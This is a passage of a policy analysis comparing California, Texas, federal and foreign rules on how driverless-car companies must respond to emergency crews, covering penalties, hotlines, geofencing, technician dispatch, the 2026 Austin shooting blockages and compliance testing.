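The car obstructed the crew for 37 minutes, but only 29 of them came after the request, so the obstruction penalty doesn't apply. If the officer had asked for a technician at 18:03, the limit would have expired at 18:33 and the company could have owed up to $10,000. The company could also have owed that much if the technician had arrived at 18:34 but needed a tow truck that took until 18:50, because the time limit keeps running after the technician arrives.

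In this example, the company may also have breached the duty to dispatch immediately, because it had electronic notice at 18:00 and dispatched nobody until 18:09. The penalty for that breach is up to $5,000. If the company had sent the technician at 18:00, the same 25-minute journey would have got them to the car at 18:25.

Under the March version, the technician would have been due at 18:18, and the company could have faced the $10,000 penalty for any interference with the crew.

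Crews therefore have good reason to request a technician early, even while the remote assistant is still trying to move the car, and to note the time of the request. One provision lets an official request a technician after deciding that remote staff can't reasonably deal with the problem. Another, which doesn't mention that condition, requires the company to send one when an official asks, so an early request should still oblige the company to act. The official can cancel the request if the car drives off.

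The wording is less clear about an emergency that ends before the car is moved. If the fire crew finished and left at 18:30 with the car still in the lane, the car would be blocking traffic but no longer obstructing an emergency response. The $10,000 penalty probably wouldn't apply, and the law sets no time limit for clearing ordinary obstructions.

### Who imposes the penalty, and what can excuse a company

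A court imposes the penalty after a city attorney or, outside city limits, a county counsel brings a civil action. Firefighters and police officers cannot issue it on the spot. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), Cortese and SEIU wanted cities to handle the penalties much as they handle traffic violations, but the committee thought courts would not read the bill that way. The final text specifies which lawyers can sue and gives any money to the city or county that brought the case.

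The $10,000 maximum applies per vehicle. Three cars that each block a crew past the limit could cost a company $30,000, while one car that blocks a crew for three hours costs at most $10,000. The law doesn't specify whether an official must request a technician separately for each car. An official who lists every number plate in one request would avoid a dispute over this.

No excuse automatically cancels the penalty. The court must consider how serious the obstruction was, how long it lasted, what harm it did and whether it was part of a pattern. It may also consider circumstances beyond the company's reasonable control that materially contributed. A crash that closed the technician's only route would be a good example. A shortage of technicians would be a much weaker excuse, because the company decides how many to employ and where to station them. Since the amounts are maximums and the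 court "may" impose them, a judge could impose no penalty.

The penalty may be too small to change how companies staff their operations. Keeping one technician on duty at all times takes 8,760 hours a year, which at an assumed $40 an hour costs about $350,000, or as much as 35 maximum penalties. Suing over a single car may also cost a city more than it recovers. The published response times could put more pressure on companies, since other cities and the DMV can read them.

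Cities can't use these penalties to enforce every part of the law. The $5,000 penalty covers failures to dispatch technicians and to notify local authorities of a fleet failure. SFCTA's summary is too broad in applying it to "other violations" generally. The penalty doesn't apply to a company that files no records or fails to acknowledge a geofencing message, although both break the law.

### The arguments over remote staff

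SEIU relied heavily on the December blackout, which it said showed that existing rules were inadequate for the number of cars already on the road. It also argued, more on labour than safety grounds, that because driverless cars replace human drivers, the new jobs should be in the United States. California Professional Firefighters, which also supported the bill, said San Francisco's fire department had reported more than 70 cases of interference at fire or medical scenes in 2023.

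The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group, wanted legislators to see how the July 2026 rules worked before adding more. This argument was fair for staffing ratios, because the 30-second limit on answering calls already addressed understaffing, but weak for technicians, because section 38751 contains nothing about them.

There was little evidence for a fixed ratio of assistants to vehicles. The Senate Transportation Committee found studies recommending anything from one assistant for every two vehicles to one for every twelve. In the study that legislators discussed most, Bogg and Birrell found that a supervisor performed best with five to seven vehicles and could handle up to nine for short periods. Supervisors with only three tended to micromanage and treat normal driving as a problem. By that measure, the March ratio would have been worse than the May one. But the study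 tested people monitoring vehicles, whereas Waymo's assistants only answer requests.

Requiring one assistant for every five vehicles across Waymo's whole fleet would have meant about 600 assistants on duty, instead of about 70. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the ratio had no connection to measures such as requests for help per hour or per mile. The objection is sound, because a company whose cars rarely request help needs fewer assistants, though any company can be overwhelmed if all its cars request help at once. The final law instead requires an immediate response, which is a better target, although the company itself estimates the peak demand it must plan for.

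The rule on where remote staff must be located lost most of its effect. The bill's findings still state that anyone giving remote input to a vehicle must be in the United States, but the operative section covers only remote drivers, and Waymo says it has none. About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, and the final law does not require the company to move them.

The licence rule also changed for legal reasons. Only state residents can get a California licence, and the Assembly Transportation Committee doubted that courts would accept what amounted to a residency requirement for a job. The committee also thought that assistants, who don't drive, should not need an American licence. The final law requires remote drivers to have a licence valid for driving in California, which may be one from another state.

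### Whether a fixed arrival time ignores distance and traffic

In *No Driver, No Oversight?*, Senator Dave Cortese's office promised crews a "guaranteed on-site contact within 10 minutes". The industry answered that no company could guarantee this everywhere in California. Opponents told the Senate Judiciary Committee that some stretches of highway have more than 60 miles between exits and that the average commute in Los Angeles takes nearly 32 minutes.

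Both examples are weaker than they seem. The committee's analysis illustrates the first with Exits 50 and 78 on Interstate 40, which it puts 63.3 miles apart. California numbers its exits by the mile, so the real distance should be about 28 miles. The commute figure is hardly relevant, because commuters don't choose where to live so that they can reach a breakdown within 10 minutes, but a company can station technicians near its cars.

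The objection about distance still holds on long rural roads. A technician driving at 65 mph takes about 26 minutes to cover 28 miles, and may have to pass the vehicle and turn back at the next exit. For now, this is mainly a problem for driverless lorries, because the DMV barred Waymo's cars from state freeways in November 2026 (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

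A 10-minute limit is feasible in a city on an ordinary day. Suppose a technician needs two minutes to set off and then averages 30 km/h. Eight minutes of driving covers 4 km by road, or about 3 km in a straight line. Five or six well-placed posts could then cover San Francisco's 121 square kilometres. If traffic slows to 10 km/h, each post covers a ninth as much area, and the city needs more than 40.

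Retrieval time depends on the number of technicians as well as their distance from the cars. Six technicians on duty, each taking half an hour per car, would need about five hours to retrieve the roughly 60 cars stranded by the December blackout, however close their posts were.

The May amendments had already allowed for unpredictable traffic by letting one arrival in ten be late, so the Assembly Transportation Committee went too far when it concluded that this unpredictability made any maximum arrival time unreasonable. The amendments' remaining weakness was that they set the same 20 minutes for central San Francisco and the Mojave Desert, a problem that separate urban and rural targets would have solved.

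A percentage target can also hide a large failure, a flaw the committee didn't raise. A company with 1,000 call-outs a year could be late for all 60 call-outs on the night of a blackout and still be on time for 94 per cent of the year's total. Such a target needs a separate standard for large failures, when crews are most likely to need the help.

The DMV's guidelines could cover both problems. In writing them, the department must consider whether an area is urban or rural, how serious the incident is, the road and traffic conditions, and whether the company has enough technicians for several incidents at once. But the law sets no penalty for failing to meet the guidelines, so in court they may serve mainly as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. The DMV has until 1 July 2028, the day the duty to dispatch technicians begins, to adopt them. Companies may therefore have to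 hire technicians and choose where to station them before knowing how quickly the department expects technicians to arrive.

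## Rules in Texas, the US Congress and other countries

Texas requires companies to tell emergency crews how to deal with their driverless vehicles, but it sets no response times. A bill in Congress would set response times nationally. Larger federal bills mostly concern whether the vehicles themselves are safe, and Congress has passed none of them.

The table compares the Texas law with two of the federal bills. For comparison, California's limits are 30 seconds to answer a call and two minutes to direct a fleet away.

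| Duty | Texas: Senate Bill 2807 | AV Emergency Response Coordination Act | SELF DRIVE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 28 May 2026 | Proposed | Proposed |
| Answer | Plan only, with no time limit | 30 seconds | No duty |
| Stop or move | No specific duty | Guide first; a binding standard about three years after enactment | Software must respond to emergency vehicles and crews; no time limit |
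| Keep away | No duty | Two minutes, or as a federal rule provides | No duty |
| Remove | Plan only: how to clear and tow the vehicle | Guide first, then the same binding standard, on how crews can tow it; no duty to send anyone | No duty |

Plans are a common requirement. *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Trefz, Ivie and colleagues, 2025), a study sponsored by the Texas and federal transport departments, collected the standards for these plans from the European Union and 13 states, including Arizona, New York and Pennsylvania. Texas was not among the 13 because it had not yet passed its law when the study ended in April 2025. A plan is useful because it sets out what a company will let emergency crews do, but on its own it does not give crews the power to require anything of the company.

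### Texas: authorisation and response plans

Texas barred its cities from regulating driverless vehicles in 2017. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, requires companies that carry goods or passengers commercially with no human driver to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV). Heavy trucks need authorisation too, without the partial exemption they have in California. Personal use of an automated vehicle doesn't need authorisation.

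To get the authorisation, a company must state in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law, carry a recording device, have insurance and can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. It must also certify that it has given the Department of Public Safety, the state police agency, a plan for emergency crews. If the documents meet these requirements, TxDMV must approve the application. The law doesn't provide for anyone to test the vehicle or call the telephone number before approval. The authorisation never expires.

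The plan must explain how to reach a "fleet support specialist", how to remove the vehicle from the road and tow it, and how to recognise whether it is driving itself. It must also include any other information about hazards that the company considers necessary. The specialist must be available whenever the vehicle is operating, which is the closest Texas comes to a duty to answer calls. A crew left on hold for 50 minutes could argue that nobody was available, but the statute sets no time limit for answering. The plan doesn't have to cover stopping a vehicle remotely or keeping a fleet out of an area, though companies can include both.

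Ordinary traffic law fills some of the gap. The driving system counts as the vehicle's operator, and any citation goes to the company that holds the authorisation. Police could therefore presumably cite a company whose car ignores an officer directing traffic. Experience with school buses suggests that citations alone don't change much. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Austin's school district issued Waymo 25 tickets between August 2025 and early March 2026 for illegally passing stopped buses, and that Waymo paid every one on time while the violations continued. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said that human drivers tend not to reoffend once ticketed.

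TxDMV can restrict or suspend a company on safety grounds only if it finds that a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and that its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. The agency's guidance for police, *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026), words the test a little more loosely, as operation that "could result in" such an injury. It would be hard to apply either version to a car that delays a fire engine without hurting anyone. A delay that led to a patient's death might qualify, but TxDMV would have to find both that the delay caused the death and that the vehicle was not in safe operational condition.

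The procedure is also slow. TxDMV must first send the company a notice with its evidence and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. If the company doesn't fix it, TxDMV issues a decision. The company has 10 days to challenge the decision, and TxDMV then has another 10 days to review it. A suspension can therefore take effect 20 days after the decision, in addition to the time allowed to fix the problem. The company can then ask for a hearing, and the suspension lapses if the state doesn't hold one within 60 days of the final determination.

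TxDMV can immediately suspend a company that fails to update its application documents within 30 days of a material change. A company can therefore lose its authorisation faster for an outdated form than for blocking an ambulance, which seems the wrong way round. Operating with no authorisation or no plan is a crime (a Class B misdemeanour), and each day counts as a separate offence.

The public has also been able to complain to TxDMV since the scheme began. According to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026), the Department of Public Safety and local police handle safety enforcement on the road.

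### The Austin shooting of 1 March 2026

Three months before those rules took effect, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 near a bar on West Sixth Street in downtown Austin. The first 911 call came at 1:58 a.m., The Austin Chronicle reports. About eight minutes later, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, which had to take another route.

A police officer spoke to Waymo through the car's outside speaker, then got in and drove it into a parking garage. The Texas Tribune, relying on a bystander's video, reported that this happened within two minutes of the officer's arrival. The car presumably blocked the street for longer, since it was there before the officer. Waymo told CBS News that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way, but the video shows it inching forward without getting clear. Both could be true, because a car halfway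 through a U-turn takes up more of the street than one that stays in its lane.

Robert Luckritz, the chief of the county ambulance service, said that crews were on the scene within 57 seconds and that he didn't believe the car had affected the response. The 57 seconds must refer to the first crew, because the ambulance that met the car did so several minutes later. Other officials agreed that the blockage on Nueces Street had not harmed patients, and the ambulance had another route. Five council members still called it "unacceptable" that emergency staff had to attend to a car during an active shooting, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*.

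A second blockage minutes later, which the viral video did not show, looks more serious. By then firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh Streets, and four or five Waymo cars backed up at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances queuing behind them. Firefighters and police used hand signals to direct the cars south. Matt Holmes, a fire department battalion chief, told a council hearing on 29 April that they tried for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote assistance. The officials' assurance about patient care covered the first blockage, and the published accounts don't say how long the second delayed the ambulances.

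Austin also expects companies to close an area of roughly 1,000 feet (300 metres) around a major emergency. Roger Patterson, a commander in the ambulance service, said that the area Waymo closed that night was "significantly smaller". City staff said Waymo also closed it too slowly. If the 1,000 feet is a radius, as Patterson described it, closing only half that radius would leave three-quarters of the intended area open to Waymo's cars.

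California's geofencing rule might have helped with both the size of the area and the delay. Austin had only an expectation, and state law forbids the city from making it a rule. Nobody has published when Austin asked for the closure, so it isn't possible to say whether Waymo would have missed California's limit, or by how much. At Guadalupe, answering within 30 seconds would have saved time only after somebody gave up on hand signals and called.

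The officer on Nueces Street could move the car because Waymo lets police drive its vehicles and Austin had trained its crews to do so. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas transport safety group, noted that no such system had existed four years earlier. San Antonio had also trained its police and firefighters, including in how to redirect cars away from a scene, but Dallas was still working out its procedures about two weeks after Waymo launched there.

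Waymo didn't attend the April hearing. It said it had already answered officials' questions and given them a confidential account that included planned improvements. From the testimony, 1 March appeared to be part of a longer pattern. William White, a police lieutenant, said officers had noticed since July 2023 that the cars obeyed traffic lights more reliably than they obeyed people directing traffic. Holmes described a Waymo car that entered a fire scene in October 2025, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water. The city had logged 248 incidents of all kinds since 2023, though it doesn't verify the reports.

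### The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act

Kevin Mullin, a Democrat who represents part of the San Francisco Bay Area, announced this bill on 28 July 2026, weeks after the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, wrote to companies about interference with emergency crews. *Rep. Mullin Introduces Bill to Standardize Autonomous Vehicles Protocol During Emergencies* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026) lists San Francisco's mayor, police chief and fire chief among those who joined him. Mullin complained that companies had made public officials "guinea pigs" for working out how to deal with the technology.

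The text he posted, U.S. House of Representatives' *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act*, begins with documents. Each company would give the Department of Transportation an emergency response guide and a shorter "rescue sheet" for use at the scene, both in a uniform format. They would have to explain how crews can:

- reach the company, including during disasters and large public events;
- tell whether the vehicle is driving itself;
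- move, disable, immobilise and tow it;
- get passengers out, or talk to them from outside;
- send notices closing an area;
- preserve and recover data and video.

A company would have to send these guides, with a named contact, to local emergency and transport agencies before its vehicles drive in their area. It would also have to submit a new version 30 days before most material changes, including software updates that affect emergency crews. The department would post every guide on a public website within 10 days. This would make the guides easier to find and compare, but each company could still have its own procedure.

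A later clause would require the department to set a minimum standard, within two years of enactment, for how companies enable crews to do everything on the list. Companies would then have a year to comply, and could ask for one more year for vehicles already on the road. A crew might therefore wait four years for a guaranteed way to get a stalled car moved. Until then, the bill would require companies to describe their methods, but would not require those methods to be effective.

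The telephone line would be required much sooner, 90 days after enactment. It would have to be open at all times, let crews coordinate with remote staff, and "respond to callers" within 30 seconds. The bill defines remote staff as people who are aware of the vehicle's situation and can move, direct or immobilise it, but it doesn't require the response to come from one of them. A company could therefore argue that a receptionist, or even a recorded menu, meets the 30-second limit. California's wording mostly rules out that argument. The bill also doesn't require a voice device in the vehicle.

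The bill's geofencing clause is stricter than California's in some ways. A company would have to comply with a notice, not just send an order to its fleet, and the two minutes would run from when the agency issues the notice rather than when the company receives it. Suppose an agency issues a notice at 20:00:00 and the company receives it at 20:01:00. In California, the company would have until 20:03:00 to direct its cars away, and if a car then entered the area despite the order, that alone would not put the company in breach. Under the bill, the company would be in breach if a car entered at 20:02:30.

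The clause is more lenient towards cars already inside the area, which may operate only to leave. A car moving slowly out through traffic would comply, but it is less clear whether a stalled car would, because it is not leaving and not obviously operating.

The two-minute limit also has a loophole, perhaps an accidental one. A company may comply within two minutes "or through the process" that the department sets in a separate rule. Read literally, this wording could let the department allow more time. The rule would be due 180 days after enactment, the same day the duty begins, so companies might have to build their systems before seeing the final procedure.

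A notice could last up to 72 hours, and the agency could end it early or reissue it. If agencies routinely asked for the full 72 hours, cars would be less likely than in California to return while a crew was still working, but a forgotten notice could keep cars out for three days after a small fire. The clause also covers any "other safety hazard", whereas California requires a sudden emergency. A city could probably use the clause before a fireworks show, which San Francisco could not do under California's rules on 4 July 2026. Companies would also have to follow any emergency order that applies to human drivers, such as an evacuation order.

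The bill's data clause only requires the guide to explain how crews can preserve and recover data and video for an investigation. It sets no minimum time for a company to keep them and no deadline for handing them over. PRIA's *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act*, a page on a site that tracks legislation, refers to "clear" data-preservation procedures, which suggests more than the clause requires. Investigators looking into a blocked ambulance would want the car's video and the log of the call, but a company could routinely delete either after a week without breaching this clause. The minimum standard could add these time limits, because it has to cover everything in the guides.

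The bill covers any vehicle with Level 3 automation or higher. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in some conditions, but a human must be ready to take over. A carmaker that sells private cars with a system that drives in motorway traffic jams would therefore have to provide the guides and the 24-hour line, even though a firefighter could speak to the driver. California's law excludes such cars because it covers only vehicles with no operator on board.

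The bill doesn't require a company to send anyone to a stalled vehicle. It defines an "unplanned stoppage event", which includes a car being unable to leave a traffic lane without help from remote staff, but the term affects only what the guides and the later standard must cover. The bill also has no clause displacing state law, so California's duties would presumably continue alongside the federal ones wherever the two don't conflict. Federal civil penalties would apply to breaches of the main duties.

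Mullin introduced the bill on 3 August as H.R. 10033, and the House referred it to two committees, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10033 (119th)* (2026). PRIA's page showed no cosponsors at the end of August, and there is no sign that either committee has acted since. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Mullin would then have to reintroduce it.

### Rival federal bills

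The SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 7390, would require a manufacturer to prepare a "safety case", a documented argument that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk (Bill Sponsor, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). Among other things, the safety case would have to explain how the system detects and responds to emergency vehicles and personnel it is likely to encounter. The manufacturer would give the safety case to NHTSA on request.

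The bill would also give passengers a way to tell the vehicle to stop safely and let them out. That could help an emergency crew if a passenger is on board and willing to use it, but the bill provides no equivalent for a firefighter outside an empty car.

The bill's effect on state rules is less certain. States could no longer prohibit the sale or introduction of a vehicle whose manufacturer has a safety case, or demand their own reports of serious crashes. The text also preserves some state and local authority, although Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) says simply that the bill would pre-empt state laws on autonomous vehicles. A rule about answering the telephone governs how a company operates, so it looks fairly safe from pre-emption. But a company refused a permit for breaking that rule might still argue that the state had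 partly prohibited its vehicles. States could still collect reports of blocked fire engines, because a car that obstructs a crew without hitting anything hasn't had a crash.

A House panel advanced the bill on 10 February 2026, but by June the parties on the Energy and Commerce Committee had not reached agreement.

The BUILD America 250 Act, H.R. 8870, is a $580 billion transport bill that would create the first federal framework for driverless trucks and buses. The House transport committee approved it 62–2 on 22 May, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), whose title, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, overstates the bill's progress. Manufacturers would have to show that a vehicle performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. Remote drivers and dispatchers would have to be in the United States. A rulemaking committee with members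 from law enforcement, industry and labour would advise on matters such as how many vehicles one remote worker may handle.

Peters and colleagues' summary mentions no hotline, geofencing power or duty to clear a stalled truck. The bill would also apply existing federal pre-emption of state truck safety laws to driverless trucks, which could affect the rules California is writing for them. In mid-November, petitioners were still urging Democrats to abandon the transport bill (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

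### Approving the vehicle and supervising the operator

The federal bills, like laws in other countries, differ in whether a regulator approves a type of vehicle or holds the company that runs the fleet to a standard of service. Approval suits anything built into the car. For example, an examiner can drive a fire engine towards a car on a test track, see whether the car pulls over, and expect every car with the same software to behave in much the same way until the next update.

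A regulator can't approve an answering time on the basis of a one-time test, because the time depends on how many people are on shift and how many other cars need help at that moment. A company could answer every test call in five seconds and still leave dispatchers on hold during the next power cut. The regulator therefore has to keep measuring answering times, and it needs a remedy that covers staffing as well as design.

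Waymo's trouble with school buses shows why one kind of rule can't replace the other. The company recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were failing to stop for school buses. In January, a Waymo car illegally passed another one in Austin after a remote assistant wrongly told it that it could go, according to federal crash investigators' preliminary findings reported by the Texas Tribune. Better software would not necessarily have prevented this, and the assistant's wrong answer would have satisfied a rule that only set a time limit for answering.

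The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 applies mainly to manufacturers. It sets the technical requirements for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer must meet them before the vehicle goes on the market, whichever company later runs the service.

Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, requires a "technical supervisor" for vehicles that drive without anyone at the wheel. The supervisor must be able to deactivate the vehicle and authorise manoeuvres from a distance, much like the remote operator in California. When a vehicle puts itself into a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay and take the steps needed for road safety. The act sets no time limit in seconds, and it gives the power to deactivate the vehicle to the supervisor, so a firefighter who needs a vehicle deactivated must first reach the supervisor.

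Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless services under local permits since April 2023. After a crash, the person supervising the vehicle must alert the fire service and send someone to the scene. This resembles the technician duty that California will introduce in 2028, but emergency crews complain more often about vehicles that obstruct them when there has been no crash.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for the authorisation of vehicles and, separately, for the licensing of companies that run them with nobody in charge on board. It also creates permits for automated passenger services. Before granting one, the government must consult the emergency services likely to be substantially affected. A fire brigade can therefore ask for an answering time or a geofencing procedure before the first car arrives, a chance Austin never had. Consultation does not oblige the government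 to require either, so much will depend on the conditions it attaches to each permit.

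## Testing whether a company can meet the requirements

California relies mainly on companies to certify that they can meet the state's emergency requirements. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reviews a good deal of paperwork and now receives regular reports of stalled cars. But its rules don't require anyone to call a company's hotline and time how long it takes to answer before the company gets a permit.

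### The compliance certificate

Section 38751 bars the California DMV from renewing or reinstating a permit, or expanding where and under what conditions a company may operate, unless the manufacturer certifies full compliance. In the text on FindLaw, the certification covers the telephone line, the voice device and the manual override, but not the two-minute geofencing duty, which comes later in the section. The DMV added geofencing to the certification through its own rules. Since 1 July 2026, a company applying to deploy driverless vehicles under 10,001 pounds has had to certify eight points, which cover emergency calls, stopping and moving vehicles, geofencing, and access to and training on any override. The person who completes the submission signs it under penalty of perjury.

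Section 38751 requires the operator who answers to be able to stop the car or get it moved, but the certificate only requires the company to have staff who can do so. If the person answering could see the car but had to transfer the crew to a colleague to have it moved, the company could still sign truthfully, but it would probably be breaching the statute.

Some companies may not have to certify for years. A driverless testing permit lasts two years, so its holder has to certify by its next renewal. A deployment permit never expires, so its holder has to certify only when it applies for certain changes, such as a new area, type of road or vehicle model, or different hours.

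Fleet size is not on that list, so a company could double the number of its cars in San Francisco without signing anything new, even though this would slow its hotline in a blackout more than most of the listed changes would. The rules for test fleets are stricter. Read literally, they require a company that adds one driverless test car to file a form, which in turn requires a new certificate.

### What the DMV asks for behind the certificate

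The main supporting document is a description of the company's safety case. The California DMV requires the description to cover how remote assistance starts, how quickly it responds, and the average and maximum delay on the link between vehicle and assistant. The company must also describe how it tests its plans for responding to incidents, for example through simulations, dry runs or tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency.

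These requirements could expose a weak system. But the response times seem to cover only requests from vehicles, so a company could report excellent times while leaving firefighters on hold. The California DMV also chose to ask how a company's evidence supports its safety case instead of asking for all the evidence, which it said "may be highly technical and voluminous". That is a reasonable concern for millions of miles of sensor data, but it doesn't apply to a log of emergency calls, which would fit in a small spreadsheet.

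The DMV described its approach to legislators on 8 June 2026. In CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026), Bernard Soriano of the DMV compared it to the federal model, in which manufacturers certify their own compliance with vehicle safety standards. His colleague Miguel Acosta added that companies must explain how they assign requests to remote assistants and how they decide how many staff they need. Tye Meeks of the California Highway Patrol said that its crash investigators had helped the DMV review and approve every company's first responder interaction plan, which contains the instructions that officers will have to follow.

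There is no known record of the DMV or any city checking compliance by placing timed test calls, sending trial geofencing messages or watching a crew use an override. The rules don't prescribe such tests, and neither the officials' opening testimony nor the committee's briefing paper mentions any. Agencies may have run some without publishing the results.

Before the DMV revised its rules, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) criticised the state's regulations for lacking sufficient transparency and performance standards. The state has since adopted the 30-second and two-minute limits but still has no routine way of measuring whether companies meet them.

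Companies must review their interaction plans and training at least once a year and update them as needed after incidents with emergency crews. They must document each review, including by issuing a new version of the training programme. If a company changes its vehicles in a way that materially affects crews, it must send the DMV and the highway patrol a revised plan before those vehicles go on the road. An inspector can easily check these steps, but it is much harder to tell from a plan whether its procedure works in the middle of the night.

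Joint exercises with fire departments would provide better evidence, but the rules don't require them. The DMV consulted first responders at two statewide round tables while writing its regulations, but these didn't test any company. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo and city agencies after the December 2025 blackout to develop emergency protocols and plans together, using a federal road safety grant. A timed exercise would be a natural next step.

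### Reports of immobilised vehicles

The reports that companies must now file on immobilised vehicles may provide the most useful new evidence. Before the rules changed, the DMV had no regular count of such incidents. It learned of them from social media and the news and, Acosta testified, from San Francisco and other cities. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) somewhat overstates the problem by saying that the DMV knew of them only from social media and the news.

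Companies with deployment permits report every quarter, and those testing without a driver report every month. The first full quarter after the rules took effect, July to September 2026, includes the 4 July fireworks. For each immobilisation, the company gives the time, the location, how long the vehicle was stopped, what staff tried and who moved it. It must also state whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle or a police or fire station, whether it interfered with an emergency scene, and whether other cars from the same fleet were stuck within 50 metres.

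The definition leaves out many of the stops that emergency crews complain about. A stop counts only if the vehicle is in an active traffic lane, cannot continue driving itself, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely. A car that blocks a fire engine for 20 minutes and then drives off by itself doesn't count. That happened to a San Francisco battalion chief in May 2023. Under this definition, Waymo might have reported only about 4 per cent of its long stops during the December blackout.

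It is unclear whether companies should count cars freed by a remote assistant. The definition seems to exclude them because an assistant doesn't drive, but the list of ways a vehicle might leave the lane includes an assistant's command. Companies could reasonably interpret this differently, which would make their totals hard to compare. The DMV could fix this with one sentence of guidance.

The reports also don't include when a crew called or how long the company took to answer. They could show that a car blocked an ambulance for 25 minutes, but not whether the crew spent those minutes on hold, waiting for a technician or trying to get the override to work. A city that can get a report could combine it with its own dispatch log to find out. Companies may redact confidential business information, and the redacted version may be available through a public records request.

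### The Public Utilities Commission's approval of August 2026

On 14 August 2026, staff of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan, which allowed the company to carry paying passengers in more of Northern and Southern California and to use its new Ojai vehicle.

The plan must cover matters such as how passengers get help during a ride and how the company handles hostile people near the car. CPUC staff check that the plan is complete. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records a protest from San Diego's public transport agency, which feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys and cited the San Francisco blackout. Staff ruled the protest out of scope because the DMV is responsible for the vehicles' safe operation on the road.

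Staff did ask Waymo in May how it would protect riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident response teams, how it limits disruption and how it communicates with riders. Staff found that this addressed their request. The decision contains no answering times and doesn't mention the fireworks six weeks earlier.

The DMV had approved the same expansion on 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout and seven months before it had to require the new certificate. Waymo therefore got both approvals for a large expansion without having to show either agency how fast it answers emergency crews. Neither agency broke its rules, because the DMV acted before the certificate existed and the commission's staff left road safety to the DMV.

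### TÜV SÜD's assessment of Waymo

In December 2024, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had found its first responder programme consistent with industry standards. Waymo probably commissioned the review itself, since Hawkins's article for The Verge, *Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test*, includes it among companies that had sought TÜV SÜD's "stamp of approval".

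The assessors compared the programme with an industry best-practice guide on dealing with first responders. They also took part in closed-course tests, where they confirmed that the car could recognise officers' instructions and handle an active accident scene. Waymo's announcement doesn't include the number of trials, success rate or answering time, so readers can't tell how demanding the tests were.

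The programme's record on public roads is much less reassuring. Hawkins noted that two months before the announcement, a Waymo car in Austin did not follow police traffic directions outside a football game. The hotline then failed San Francisco's dispatchers in June and December 2025, and in March 2026 hand signals failed to clear a line of Waymo cars in Austin.

These failures don't prove the assessment was wrong. A car can follow one officer's signals on a closed course and still fail on a crowded street with several people waving, and both the software and the fleet have changed since 2024. As far as Waymo's account shows, the assessors never tested the hotline with many calls coming in at once. Their conclusion is evidence that Waymo had a sensible programme in 2024, but it is very weak evidence of how Waymo would perform in difficult conditions in 2026.

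A later TÜV SÜD audit has the same limitation. Waymo (2025) reported that TÜV SÜD reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff to examine how Waymo manages its safety cases. Such an audit can show that a company follows its own procedures, but not how long a dispatcher waits.

Waymo had trained more than 15,000 first responders from over 75 agencies by December 2024, and has since more than doubled both numbers. The training probably helps, but over roughly the same period, officials in Austin and San Francisco said that the cars' behaviour around emergencies had got worse. The number of people trained is therefore a poor measure of performance. A better measure would be the share of trained crews who can stop and move a car six months after training.

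### Mayor Lurie's proposal

After the July fireworks, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the state to require this kind of evidence. His letter to Toks Omishakin, the state's transportation secretary, called on companies to demonstrate readiness for major events "through testing and exercises" before deployment. Alvarez (2026), in *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie calls for tougher robotaxi rules*, quotes its slogan, "Prove it before you deploy it", and describes the proposal as applying to expansions as well as launches. Companies would have to show that they can:

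- quickly remove disabled vehicles from traffic lanes;
- reroute their service during an emergency;
- share live operational data with local agencies;
- cope with unusually heavy traffic and demand.

Waymo replied that it had supported the NBA All-Star Weekend and the football World Cup, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). It did not say whether it would accept a test. The state does not appear to have answered publicly.

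Waymo's reply is partly convincing, because a real event is in some ways a better test than a drill. But an event that goes well is good evidence only if the company reports how many cars were nearby, how many stalled and how long crews waited. It also may not have put any strain on the hotline. Waymo can also cite research, reported by Axios, crediting its cars with 35 per cent fewer crashes in San Francisco. That matters a great deal for overall safety, but crash figures don't include cars that block an ambulance without crashing.

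The published parts of the letter don't specify a pass mark or who would decide whether a company had met it. Without those, a company could end up showing "readiness" with another document it writes about itself. The DMV may not need a new regulation to start, because it can already ask an applicant for any further information it considers necessary to assess safety, which would seem to include test results.

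### How many test calls are enough

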